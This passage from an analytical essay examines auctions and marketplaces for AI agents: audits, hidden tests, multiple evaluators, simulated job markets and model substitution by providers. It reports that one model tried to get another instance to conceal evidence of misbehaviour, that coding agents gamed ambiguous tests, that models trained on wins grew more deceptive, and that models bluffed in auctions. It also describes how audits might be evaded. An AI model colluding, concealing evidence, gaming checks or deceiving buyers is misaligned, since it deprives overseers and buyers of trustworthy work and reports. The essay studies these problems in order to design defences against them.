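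| Penalty | Audits always detect cheating | Audits detect it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 job in 2 | Every job |
| 50 | 1 job in 5 | 2 jobs in 5 |
| 100 | 1 job in 10 | 1 job in 5 |
| 200 | 1 job in 20 | 1 job in 10 |

Polishing is worth 10 to agent A in the example, so the table applies to A. An audit catches A only when the evaluator has accepted bad work. The evaluator accepts 80% of A's jobs and only 30% are good, so this happens in half of them. With a penalty of 50, the buyer has to audit more than two in five accepted jobs to deter A from polishing.

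If a careful audit costs 15, the buyer spends about 5 per job on audits when it hires an honest C, out of a gain of 30. For a security review, the audit may be a second review that costs as much as the first. At 40 per audit, the buyer would spend about 14 per job, nearly half its gain.

A larger penalty reduces the number of audits needed and their total cost, but the agent must put up a larger deposit to back it. Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly fail one in 20 of the good jobs they audit, C pays an average of 0.9 in penalties per good job. Quadrupling the penalty and auditing a quarter as often leaves that average unchanged, but C then loses 200 on rare occasions instead of 50 more often.

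Audits that work well find very little, so the buyer will be tempted to stop paying for them. A marketplace that announces its audit rate and publishes the results would find it harder to cut audits quietly.

The detection rate is the hardest number in the formula to know. METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it. It would worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that audits are deterring agents or that audits no longer catch the cheating. To tell the difference, a marketplace could slip work it knows is bad into the audits and count how much the auditors catch.

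### Sampled checks of claimed quality

When a job has many similar pieces, the buyer can check a sample of them and base the payment on the result. In *Test-Time Compute Games*, Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) designed an auction of this kind for companies that answer queries with language models. They designed it to address a different problem, which is that companies that charge for computing profit from using more of it than an answer is worth.

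In one example, a provider can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1. Its only rival can reach 50% for $0.50 or 95% for $10. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, and both providers charge 25% above cost. The first provider offers the user a better deal than its rival in either mode, so it chooses its more expensive mode, which earns it $0.25 instead of about $0.06. The extra 20 points of accuracy are worth $0.40 to the user but cost $0.75 to produce.

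One proposed remedy is a scoring auction, which pays the winner the value of its quality to the user minus the value of the rival's best offer. In this example, the rival's best offer is worth $0.50 to the user ($1.00 for 50% accuracy, minus $0.50). The first provider chooses the cheap mode because it makes $0.65 there and $0.30 in the expensive one. In simulated markets, the auction increased total surplus by 25% with ordinary models and by 4% with reasoning models, compared with charging for computing.

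Providers could still claim higher quality than they deliver. In an extended version of the auction, the platform evaluates a random sample of the winner's answers and uses the measured quality to set the payment. It uses the claimed quality only to help decide who wins. Suppose the second provider claims 95% accuracy but answers in its cheap mode. Its offer appears to be worth $1.40, which beats the first provider's $1.15. But its measured quality is worth only $1.00, which is $0.15 less than the first provider's offer, so it owes that $0.15 on top of its cost of $0.50. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that no provider can do better than report its quality truthfully, and that each will also choose the amount of computing that produces the most surplus.

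The proof requires the measured quality to be right on average, though not in every sample. With 50 answers and a true accuracy of 50%, the measurement is typically off by about 7 points, or $0.14 in this example. A provider with many customers can ignore errors that average out, but neither it nor a buyer can ignore a measure that is consistently wrong. If the check overrates polished answers, it will do so just as often in a sample.

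The main benefit of sampling is that the buyer can use a better check, since a specialist who could not read 1,000 answers may be able to read 50. If the specialist is not misled by A's polish, A's average payment falls to 30 − 50 = −20. After subtracting its cost, A loses 40 per task, the same as when it lied to a perfect evaluator. This works only if A cannot tell which answers the specialist will read.

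Sampling can also work within a single job. Suppose a research summary has 100 references and ten of them do not support the claims attached to them. A buyer who checks ten references at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the bad ones. Sampling is not possible when the job is to answer a single question, such as whether to buy a particular company. Artola Velasco and colleagues also warn that when rivals' bids help set the payment, providers may collude, and checking the winner's work does not prevent that.

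### Hidden and changing tests

Zhao and colleagues' results show how much a buyer can learn from tests the agent has not seen. Even imperfect tests can help. If they lower the acceptance rate of A's polished work from 80% to below 70%, C wins the auction again.

Hidden tests are expensive to write. Tasks in *SpecBench* have on average 93 hidden tests and 59 visible ones. Each task also comes with a complete working program, about 19,500 lines long on average, which proves that an honest solution can pass. A buyer who already had such a program would not need to hire an agent. Hidden tests therefore suit marketplaces where the same kind of task comes up often enough to spread the cost.

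That repetition also makes the tests less effective over time. Each time the marketplace accepts or rejects a job, the agent's owner learns something about what the tests contain. An owner with a thousand jobs learns a lot, so the marketplace has to keep replacing the tests.

Hidden tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the original SWE-bench had tests so specific that they could reject correct fixes, and task descriptions that could be read in several ways when the tests covered only one. OpenAI had expert software engineers review 1,699 problems to produce the Verified version, but has since stopped using that version too.

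Unfair tests may encourage gaming. *EvilGenie* (2025) studied coding agents on ordinary problems and on ambiguous ones, where the tests rejected some solutions that a reader could consider correct. One form of gaming appeared in at most about 2% of cases on the ordinary problems and in 22% to 44% on the ambiguous ones. The percentages for the ambiguous problems are all multiples of one ninth, so there may have been only a handful of them, but the difference is large. A buyer may reduce gaming more cheaply by writing a clearer task description than by adding tests.

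The buyer has a financial reason to tolerate unfair tests. Suppose its tests reject a fifth of all good work and every agent knows this. C's acceptance rate falls to 72% and its score to 32, and B's score falls to 18. C still wins, but its average profit drops from 20 to 14, while the buyer's gain rises from 30 to 36. C stops bidding only when the tests reject more than about 55% of its good work. An independent party should therefore write the tests, or at least hear complaints about them.

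The rule also requires the buyer to commit to the evaluator before the bidding. The buyer can do this and still keep the tests secret by publishing a hash of the test file, like the hash that agents on NEAR AI's marketplace submit with their work. After the job, the buyer reveals the tests so that agents can check them against the hash. The agents still bid without knowing the tests, so they will estimate their chances less accurately. In the formula for lost surplus, secrecy lowers the evaluator's error and raises the agents' error.

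For a security review, the buyer can plant some weaknesses and pay the reviewer according to how many of them it finds. This is one of the few ways to check a report that lists no weaknesses. The planted weaknesses have to resemble real ones, or an agent can learn to look only for the planted kind, and the buyer must remove them afterwards.

### Several independent evaluators

An agent that has learned to satisfy one evaluator may not satisfy another. The evaluator in the example accepts 50 of every 70 bad jobs that A polishes. Suppose the buyer adds a second evaluator that A fools equally often but independently of the first, and pays only if both accept. A's pass rate falls from 80% to about 66%, its score falls to 46, and C wins.

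But more evaluators also reject more good work. If each one wrongly rejects 5%, the pair rejects nearly 10%, which lowers C's score to 41.2 and A's to 42.8, so A narrowly wins after all. With a third evaluator, C wins by 37.2 to 31.2. The buyer therefore needs three evaluators to undo the effect of polishing on one, and it has to pay for all three on every job.

This calculation depends on the evaluators making different mistakes. Two copies of the same language model will tend to accept the same polished work, and if the copies always agree, A's acceptance rate stays at 80% however many the buyer adds. Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text. An agent and an evaluator that run on the same model could also collude. METR mentions that OpenAI reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another instance of the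 model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

Human reviewers fail in different ways from automated tests, as the maintainers' verdicts on bug fixes show. They are slow and expensive. They also disagree with one another, which is why METR measured how often its maintainers rejected the original fixes. A buyer could use human reviewers only when automated evaluators disagree. This saves money but misses work that fools every automated evaluator.

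### Delayed payment

Faults can also show up after delivery, often in ways that the agent could not prepare for. The buyer can pay part of the fee at once and hold back the rest until faults have had time to appear. If a fault caused by cutting corners has a 25% chance of surfacing within six months, holding back 40 is enough to cancel out a saving of 10.

Honest agents have to wait for their money as long as dishonest ones. At an interest rate of 1% a month, a six-month delay on a payment of 40 costs the agent 2.4 per job. The agent will include this in its bid, so the buyer pays part of it.

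After six months, it is harder to tell who caused a fault. By then the buyer's staff and other agents may have changed the program, and the buyer saves money if it can blame the original agent. A reliable record of who delivered what would help. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that agents log their messages and results on a blockchain, a shared record that no participant can rewrite. They tested the system only in a simulation of 50 rounds. Such a log could show that an agent's file had changed since delivery, but someone would still have to decide whether the change caused the fault.

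Waiting to judge the work doesn't help if its faults never come to light, as when a security review misses a weakness that no attacker ever finds. And a buyer who makes a bad investment because of a market report may blame the economy instead of the report.

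## Whether competition teaches AI agents to win rather than to work well

Auction theory usually takes bidders' abilities as given, but AI agents change. An agent can adjust its bids after seeing which ones won, and its owner can rewrite its instructions or train the underlying model on past results. If a market rewards winning jobs more than doing them well, these changes may help agents win more often without improving their work.

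### A simulated job market

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a freelance platform called AI-Work. In each of 100 rounds, the platform lists up to 16 jobs that call for four different skills, with budgets of roughly $4 to $10. Each round, an agent either bids on up to five jobs or trains one skill. It can win at most three jobs a round, and in the main experiments it receives the price it bid regardless of the quality of the work.

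The platform scores each bid on the agent's reputation for the skill, with a weight of 0.6, and on the price as a share of the budget, with a weight of 0.4. If an agent with a reputation of 0.8 out of 1 bids the full $10 budget for a job, an agent with a reputation of 0.5 has to bid $4.94 to match its score. The platform adds a little random noise to represent clients' tastes, then matches jobs to agents according to the scores and the agents' order of preference.

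Each finished job gets a quality score between 0 and 1. For every agent and skill, the platform keeps one running total of the quality delivered (the score) and another of the quality missing (1 minus the score). When a new score arrives, the platform halves both totals and adds the new result. Reputation is the delivered share of the combined total, moved somewhat towards the market's recent average score. An agent that has long scored 0.9 in a market that averages 0.6 has a reputation of 0.8. If its owner switches to a worse model and its scores drop to 0.3, its reputation falls to 0.6 after one round, 0.5 after two, and eventually about 0.4.

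Eight language models competed with one another and with two fixed bidding rules. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Bidder | Share of all earnings | Winning bid (% of budget) | Bids won | Rounds spent training | Average reputation (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55 | 92.6% | 2.9% | 3.34 |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74 | 58.9% | 1.9% | 2.80 |
| GLM-4.5 | 13.0% | 78 | 55.8% | 5.6% | 3.06 |
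| Qwen3-235B | 12.7% | 87 | 47.1% | 10.9% | 2.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 73 | 52.6% | 13.0% | 3.36 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 9.9% | 79 | 44.6% | 6.0% | 3.05 |
| Kimi K2 | 9.6% | 76 | 50.4% | 12.0% | 3.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86 | 18.6% | 0.0% | 2.68 |
| Fixed rule: same jobs every round | 7.1% | 91 | 33.7% | 20.8% | 2.82 |
| Fixed rule: highest budgets first | 5.2% | 80 | 21.9% | 11.1% | 3.33 |

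OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B earned the most by charging the least. Its lead over the next few models could be chance, since earnings varied widely between runs. Qwen3 charged 87% of the budget and earned nearly as much, so underbidding was not the only way to succeed. The two most successful models hardly trained at all, so the market seems to reward winning more than improving.

But a model that seldom chose training may simply have been responding sensibly to AI-Work's rules, which give agents little reason to choose it. An agent that bids and wins nothing gets the same training as one that chose to train, in the skill needed for the first job on its list. It can therefore ask a high price for a job in a skill it would like to improve, and either earn well or get the training.

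The simulation also leaves out the behaviour that worries buyers most, which is cutting corners. In the main experiments, no agent did a job. The quality of the work was the agent's skill, a number that started at 0.4, with random variation of about 5%. Each training session closed a tenth of the remaining gap between the skill and 1. An agent could not save effort on a job, and a job cost it nothing, so even a very low bid was profitable. Chiu and colleagues explain that moral hazard is hard to measure in a confined setting and that they studied the choice between bidding and training instead. Their results therefore only concern how agents price their work and whether they invest in improving it.

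### Better instructions, same skills

An owner can make an agent more successful without making it more skilful. Chiu and colleagues wrote a set of instructions that told the agent to assess its own abilities, study its rivals and plan several rounds ahead. They tested these instructions against two standard ways of prompting the same model, GPT-5, in 25 markets of 16 agents each. Agents with the new instructions earned 14.3% of the money, compared with 9.7% and 9.3% for the standard prompts.

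The higher-earning agents' extra income seems to have come mostly from better choices about which jobs to pursue and what to charge. They did not earn more by becoming better all round. They trained in 7.1% of rounds, compared with 13.9% for agents with one of the standard prompts, and their average reputation was slightly lower (2.83 stars against 2.97). They specialised more, and their reputation in their best skill was about the same as that of the others (4.7 stars against 4.6).

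Clients may also gain from this, since they are better off when agents stick to work they do well. Of the three parts of the instructions, the one about assessing one's own abilities raised earnings the most, so the market rewarded agents for knowing their limits, which is part of what an auction is meant to do.

What agents learned from competition in this simulation also depended on how clients scored their bids. When Chiu and colleagues raised the weight on price from 0.1 to 0.9, the agents with the new instructions cut their bids from 93% of the budget to 62%. When clients put more weight on reputation, agents invested more in their skills.

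### Published prices and pay for performance

Chiu and colleagues tested two changes to the market's rules. The first let agents see the previous round's winning prices. Over the last ten rounds, the average winning bid was 61% of the budget when agents saw past prices and 71% when they did not. In the first ten rounds, though, winning bids were slightly higher when agents saw past prices.

Published prices lowered the late winning bids in all ten versions of the market tested, which differed in scoring rules, reputation systems and other features. Each comparison rests on only five runs, but the consistency makes the effect on prices fairly convincing.

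Making past prices public did not consistently reduce training. Chiu and colleagues argue that price competition discourages agents from investing in their skills, and one of their charts shows less training when past prices were public. But in the ten repeated comparisons, training late in the run fell in only five. In the version closest to the original market, it rose from 14.4% of rounds to 21.4%. Over whole runs, training averaged about 19% of rounds whether or not past prices were public.

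The second change tied pay to performance, so an agent that delivered work of quality 0.6 received 60% of its bid. Average client utility, a measure of how well clients did, rose from 0.31 to 0.66, with increases in all ten versions of the market. The share of rounds spent on training rose only from 19.3% to 23.7%, and late in the run it increased in just four of the ten versions.

Client utility probably doubled because clients paid less for poor work, since four or five extra training sessions in 100 rounds could hardly explain so large a gain. For the same work, an agent with a skill of 0.6 that bids 80% of the budget costs its client 80% of the budget under a flat fee and 48% under performance pay. Chiu and colleagues do not explain how they calculated client utility, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Performance pay clearly protected clients, but the simulation is weak evidence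 that it made agents better.

Chiu and colleagues also speculate that if clients could verify quality, reputation would matter less and agents would compete on price alone, pushing prices down faster. That would follow if clients used verification only to reject work below some standard. If clients paid on results instead, as Porter and colleagues propose, agent C would still beat A and B despite having the highest costs.

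### Agents that do many jobs at once

Unlike a human freelancer, an AI agent can take every job it wins, which leaves less work for others. In AI-Work, letting agents do more jobs at once gave those with the best reputations a larger share of the work.

Chiu and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents do equally well and approaches 1 when a single agent takes everything. In markets of 100 agents that bid at random, it was 0.70 when all the jobs needed the same skill and 0.24 when they were spread over 64 skills. Because these agents had no strategy, the concentration came from the market's rules. The pattern also appeared with 64 language model agents, where going from four skills to 16 lowered the coefficient from 0.66 to 0.57.

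Concentration affects long-run quality because agents that never win have no record and little chance to learn on the job. AI-Work reduces this problem by training losing bidders for free, which a real market would not do. Chiu and colleagues suggest keeping a separate reputation for each skill, so that newcomers can establish themselves in a niche, and making agents with lower reputations somewhat more likely to be matched. The second measure means knowingly sending some clients an agent that looks worse.

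### Training a model on what buyers choose

The agents in AI-Work adapted only by reading about earlier rounds, and the underlying models stayed the same. An owner with many past bids could also train the model on the ones that won. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this kind of training on sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts instead of bids.

El and Zou used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For the sales test, each model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 electronic products, based on Amazon descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities, and each chose which product to buy. El and Zou then trained each model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the reasons the customers gave. Finally, each trained model's pitches competed with those of the original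 model for 1,024 other products.

El and Zou instructed the model to stay true to the product description, and had another model, GPT-4o, check its pitches for misrepresentation. GPT-4o also checked the posts, which the model wrote from news articles, for figures that were not in the article. El and Zou called these figures disinformation. In the table, the gain is the trained model's share of choices minus 50%.

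| Model and training | Gain in sales (points) | Misrepresentation in pitches | Gain on social media (points) | Disinformation in posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, choices only | 0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% | 5.44 | 1.66% → 3.97% |
| Qwen, choices and reasons | 0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% | 7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Llama, choices only | 6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% | 2.82 | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Llama, choices and reasons | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% | 2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

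El and Zou conclude that models become less honest as they gain an advantage. They report in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. When Llama learned only from customers' choices, its sales rose 6.26 points and its deceptive marketing rose by 5.7% of its starting level. The 14.0% rise came from the run that also used customers' reasons. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populist language.

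The full results support a weaker claim. Misrepresentation increased in all four sales runs, but it rose least in the runs where sales grew most. Qwen's largest increase in misrepresentation, more than half, came with almost no gain in sales. Disinformation on social media more than doubled for Qwen and fell for Llama, even though both models became more popular. Disinformation in campaign speeches rose in all four runs.

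The absolute numbers are also small. Llama's rate of misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand. When GPT-4o checked the original Llama's pitches three times, its estimates ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so the increase could be due to variation in the checking.

Most of Llama's gain in sales must also have come from something other than misrepresentation, such as a livelier style. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, those pitches would account for at most 0.3 of the 5.9 points Llama gained. Where dishonesty increased, it seems to have been more a side effect of the training than the way the models won.

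When El and Zou replaced the personalities with simple profiles of age, sex, education, income and place of residence, misrepresentation again rose in all four sales runs, but disinformation in campaign speeches did not change on average. They also checked their results by showing people pairs of pitches, one by Llama before training and one by Llama after it had learned from choices and reasons. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. This evidence is somewhat weaker than the paper's statistical test suggests, because the test treats the 925 answers as independent when they came from 38 people judging 49 products.

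El and Zou also did not train a control model on pitches chosen at random, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to customers' choices. Training a model further on its own writing might make it less careful with facts, whichever pitches the trainer picks.

### From sales pitches to bids

The same thing could plausibly happen with bids. Suppose one in ten of an agent's proposals exaggerates its abilities, and an exaggerated proposal beats a plain one 60% of the time. The owner has the agent write two proposals for each job and trains it on the winner. In 18% of the pairs only one proposal exaggerates, and in 1% both do, so 0.6 × 18% + 1% = 11.8% of the winning proposals exaggerate. If the trained agent exaggerates at that rate and the owner repeats the process, the share reaches 43% after ten rounds, without anyone intending it and possibly without the owner noticing.

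El and Zou trained their models for a single round, which may be one reason the effects were small. Their experiment doesn't show whether the effects grow with repetition.

The calculation assumes that exaggerated proposals keep beating honest ones. If buyers find out afterwards and exaggerated proposals win only 40% of the time, their share falls from 10% to 8.2% in the first round and keeps falling. The simulated customers never received the product, so they could not learn that a pitch was false. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented claims and so reduce the problem.

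These findings apply to task auctions only if buyers read proposals and don't just compare prices, agents' owners train on which proposals won, and agents face little penalty for false claims. The first condition is more likely to hold in NEAR AI's marketplace, where the user picks a bid, than in a sealed auction where a formula picks the winner. The third is less likely to hold when agents are paid on results.

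Simulated customers are a reasonable stand-in if the buyers are AI agents too. El and Zou argue that training on simulated buyers closely resembles the real situation when one language model writes the offers and another chooses among them. An agent's owner could train it against a copy of the buyers' model, at little cost, before bidding.

Even with these assumptions, the experiment shows only how training affects a model's descriptions of products. The models described goods that somebody else had made, so they could not do worse work. An agent that has learned to oversell itself may still do its jobs as carefully as before. Buyers then find it harder to choose between agents, which is adverse selection, but paying for results can still fix this. An agent that has learned to do less work and hide it behind a convincing report would be harder to deal with, and El and Zou did not test for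 that.

### Bluffing in auctions

*Do Language Models Deceive?*, a 2026 study of simulated art auctions, reports that language models used deception in 44% of competitive interactions without being told to. This figure is not directly comparable with El and Zou's results, which sound far less severe, because the two studies count different things.

The models classified their own tactics, which included "false disinterest and strategic misdirection", and their private reasoning differed from their public statements. These labels are an uncertain measure because a model may call ordinary reticence deception or mislead a rival without labelling it so. Human bidders also commonly pretend not to want a painting, which misleads competitors rather than the person who pays for the work.

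The models in these auctions were buyers, whereas agents in a task auction are sellers. The nearest equivalent for a seller is to bid above its cost to keep a margin, much as Eisenstein's agents did. Such a bid does not show how good the seller's work is.

The result is more worrying for auctions in which agents write free-text proposals. It indicates that a model can privately reach one conclusion and state another when it has something to gain, without anyone asking it to. If that extends to statements about its own abilities, buyers would learn little from its proposal. Better records would not correct deliberate exaggeration as they might honest overconfidence, because the agent would already know the truth and have a reason not to state it.

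### Selling a cheaper model under the same name

Competition can reward winning over working well even if no model learns anything, because an agent's owner can choose to put winning first. The market for access to language models is a good place to look for this, because several companies may offer the same model at different prices, and a buyer who picks the cheapest cannot easily tell which model produced the answers.

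Suppose an honest provider spends $8 to process a million tokens with the advertised model and charges $10. Another provider secretly uses a smaller model that costs $2. At the same price, it earns $8 instead of $2. It can also cut its price to $7, below the honest provider's cost, and still earn $5. Buyers who compare only prices will move to the dishonest provider, and an honest one will have to leave the market or switch to a smaller model too. Klein and Leffler's argument about competition works the same way, with promised quality in place of the advertised model.

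Providers can also manipulate the number of tokens they bill for. Users pay for all the tokens a model generates, including intermediate reasoning they never see. A provider that cuts its price per token by 20% and bills for 25% more tokens receives the same total but looks cheaper when users compare prices per token. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite theoretical work on practices such as misreporting the number of tokens, adding unnecessary reasoning, and running a cheaper model than the user paid for.

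Their own analysis shows that a market can settle into wasteful behaviour without anyone cheating. In their model, providers take turns changing how much computing they use per answer whenever a change would raise their profit. They prove that this process always ends at a point where no provider can gain by changing again. In general, that point does not produce the largest surplus. In tests with real models on standard benchmarks, the inefficiency reached 19%.

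These analyses show what providers would gain by switching models, but not how often they do so. An audit could measure this, at least for models whose weights are public. The auditor runs its own copy of the model, sends the same questions to the provider and compares the answers. If the real model gets 80% of the questions right and the substitute 70%, about 140 questions give an 80% chance of detecting the switch at the usual 5% significance level.

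A provider trying to avoid detection would substitute the smaller model only some of the time. If it does so for one request in ten, the success rate drops from 80% to 79%, and the auditor needs about 12,700 questions to detect the change. Comparing the wording of the answers would reveal more than counting correct ones, because two models that are right equally often still phrase things differently. But a provider that recognises the auditor's questions can avoid detection by using the larger model to answer them.

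It is easier to establish that a provider has swapped models than that work in most task auctions is poor, because whether a particular model produced an answer is a matter of fact. Finding out can still take many questions, and a buyer who hires an agent for a single security review has neither a reference copy of the agent nor enough answers to compare. If audits find that providers swap models, there would be little reason to expect better behaviour where audits aren't possible.

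### Separating better bids from better work

An experiment could test directly whether competition improves agents' bids, their work, or both. Experimenters would train copies of one agent on different records. One copy would learn from winning bids and the fixed-fee jobs that followed. Another would learn from jobs that independent experts judged to be good. A third would learn from bids and jobs picked at random, the control missing from El and Zou's study.

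The agents would have to do real tasks and pay for their own computing out of their earnings, so that they could gain by doing less work. In the first group, payment should not depend on the experts' verdicts, because the agents would then be learning from the quality of their work.

After training, each copy would bid against the original agent, and the experimenters would record how often it won. They would also assign tasks to the copies at random and have experts judge the results without knowing which copy produced them. Random assignment matters most because an agent may choose easier jobs after training, so the quality of its work on the jobs it wins does not show whether it has become better at any given job.

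The table shows four possible results for an agent that originally succeeded at 60% of the tasks but claimed 70%. The figures are invented.

| What the agent learned | Auctions won against the original | Success rate it claims | Success rate on tasks assigned by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| To exaggerate | 60% | 85% | 60% |
| To save effort and bid less | 60% | 70% | 50% |
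| To do better work | 60% | 80% | 70% |

All three kinds of learning produce the same number of wins, so a marketplace could not tell them apart from auction results alone. An agent may also learn more than one of these at once. The experimenters could separate them further by having the trained copy write the bids while the original does the work, and then swapping the roles. If the trained copy's bids win more often when the original does the work, the agent has learned something about bidding. If buyers are worse off when the trained copy does the work, it has learned something about cutting corners.

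The experimenters would need about 390 tasks for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50%. They should also train several copies on each record, because training runs may differ by chance. El and Zou repeated the checks on their models' output three times, but that does not show how much the models would vary between training runs.

A useful experiment would repeat the training for several rounds, with buyers who learn about the quality of the work in one version and not in the other. If agents exaggerate more and put in less effort over the rounds only when buyers stay ignorant, the cause is the buyers' lack of information, and better checks would reduce the problem. If this happens in both versions, owners would have to change how they train their agents.

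A marketplace could run a smaller version of this continuously by assigning one task in 20 to a randomly chosen agent and having experts judge the results. As long as agents cannot tell which tasks these are, the marketplace could check whether new versions of an agent that win a larger share of auctions also succeed more often on the randomly assigned tasks.
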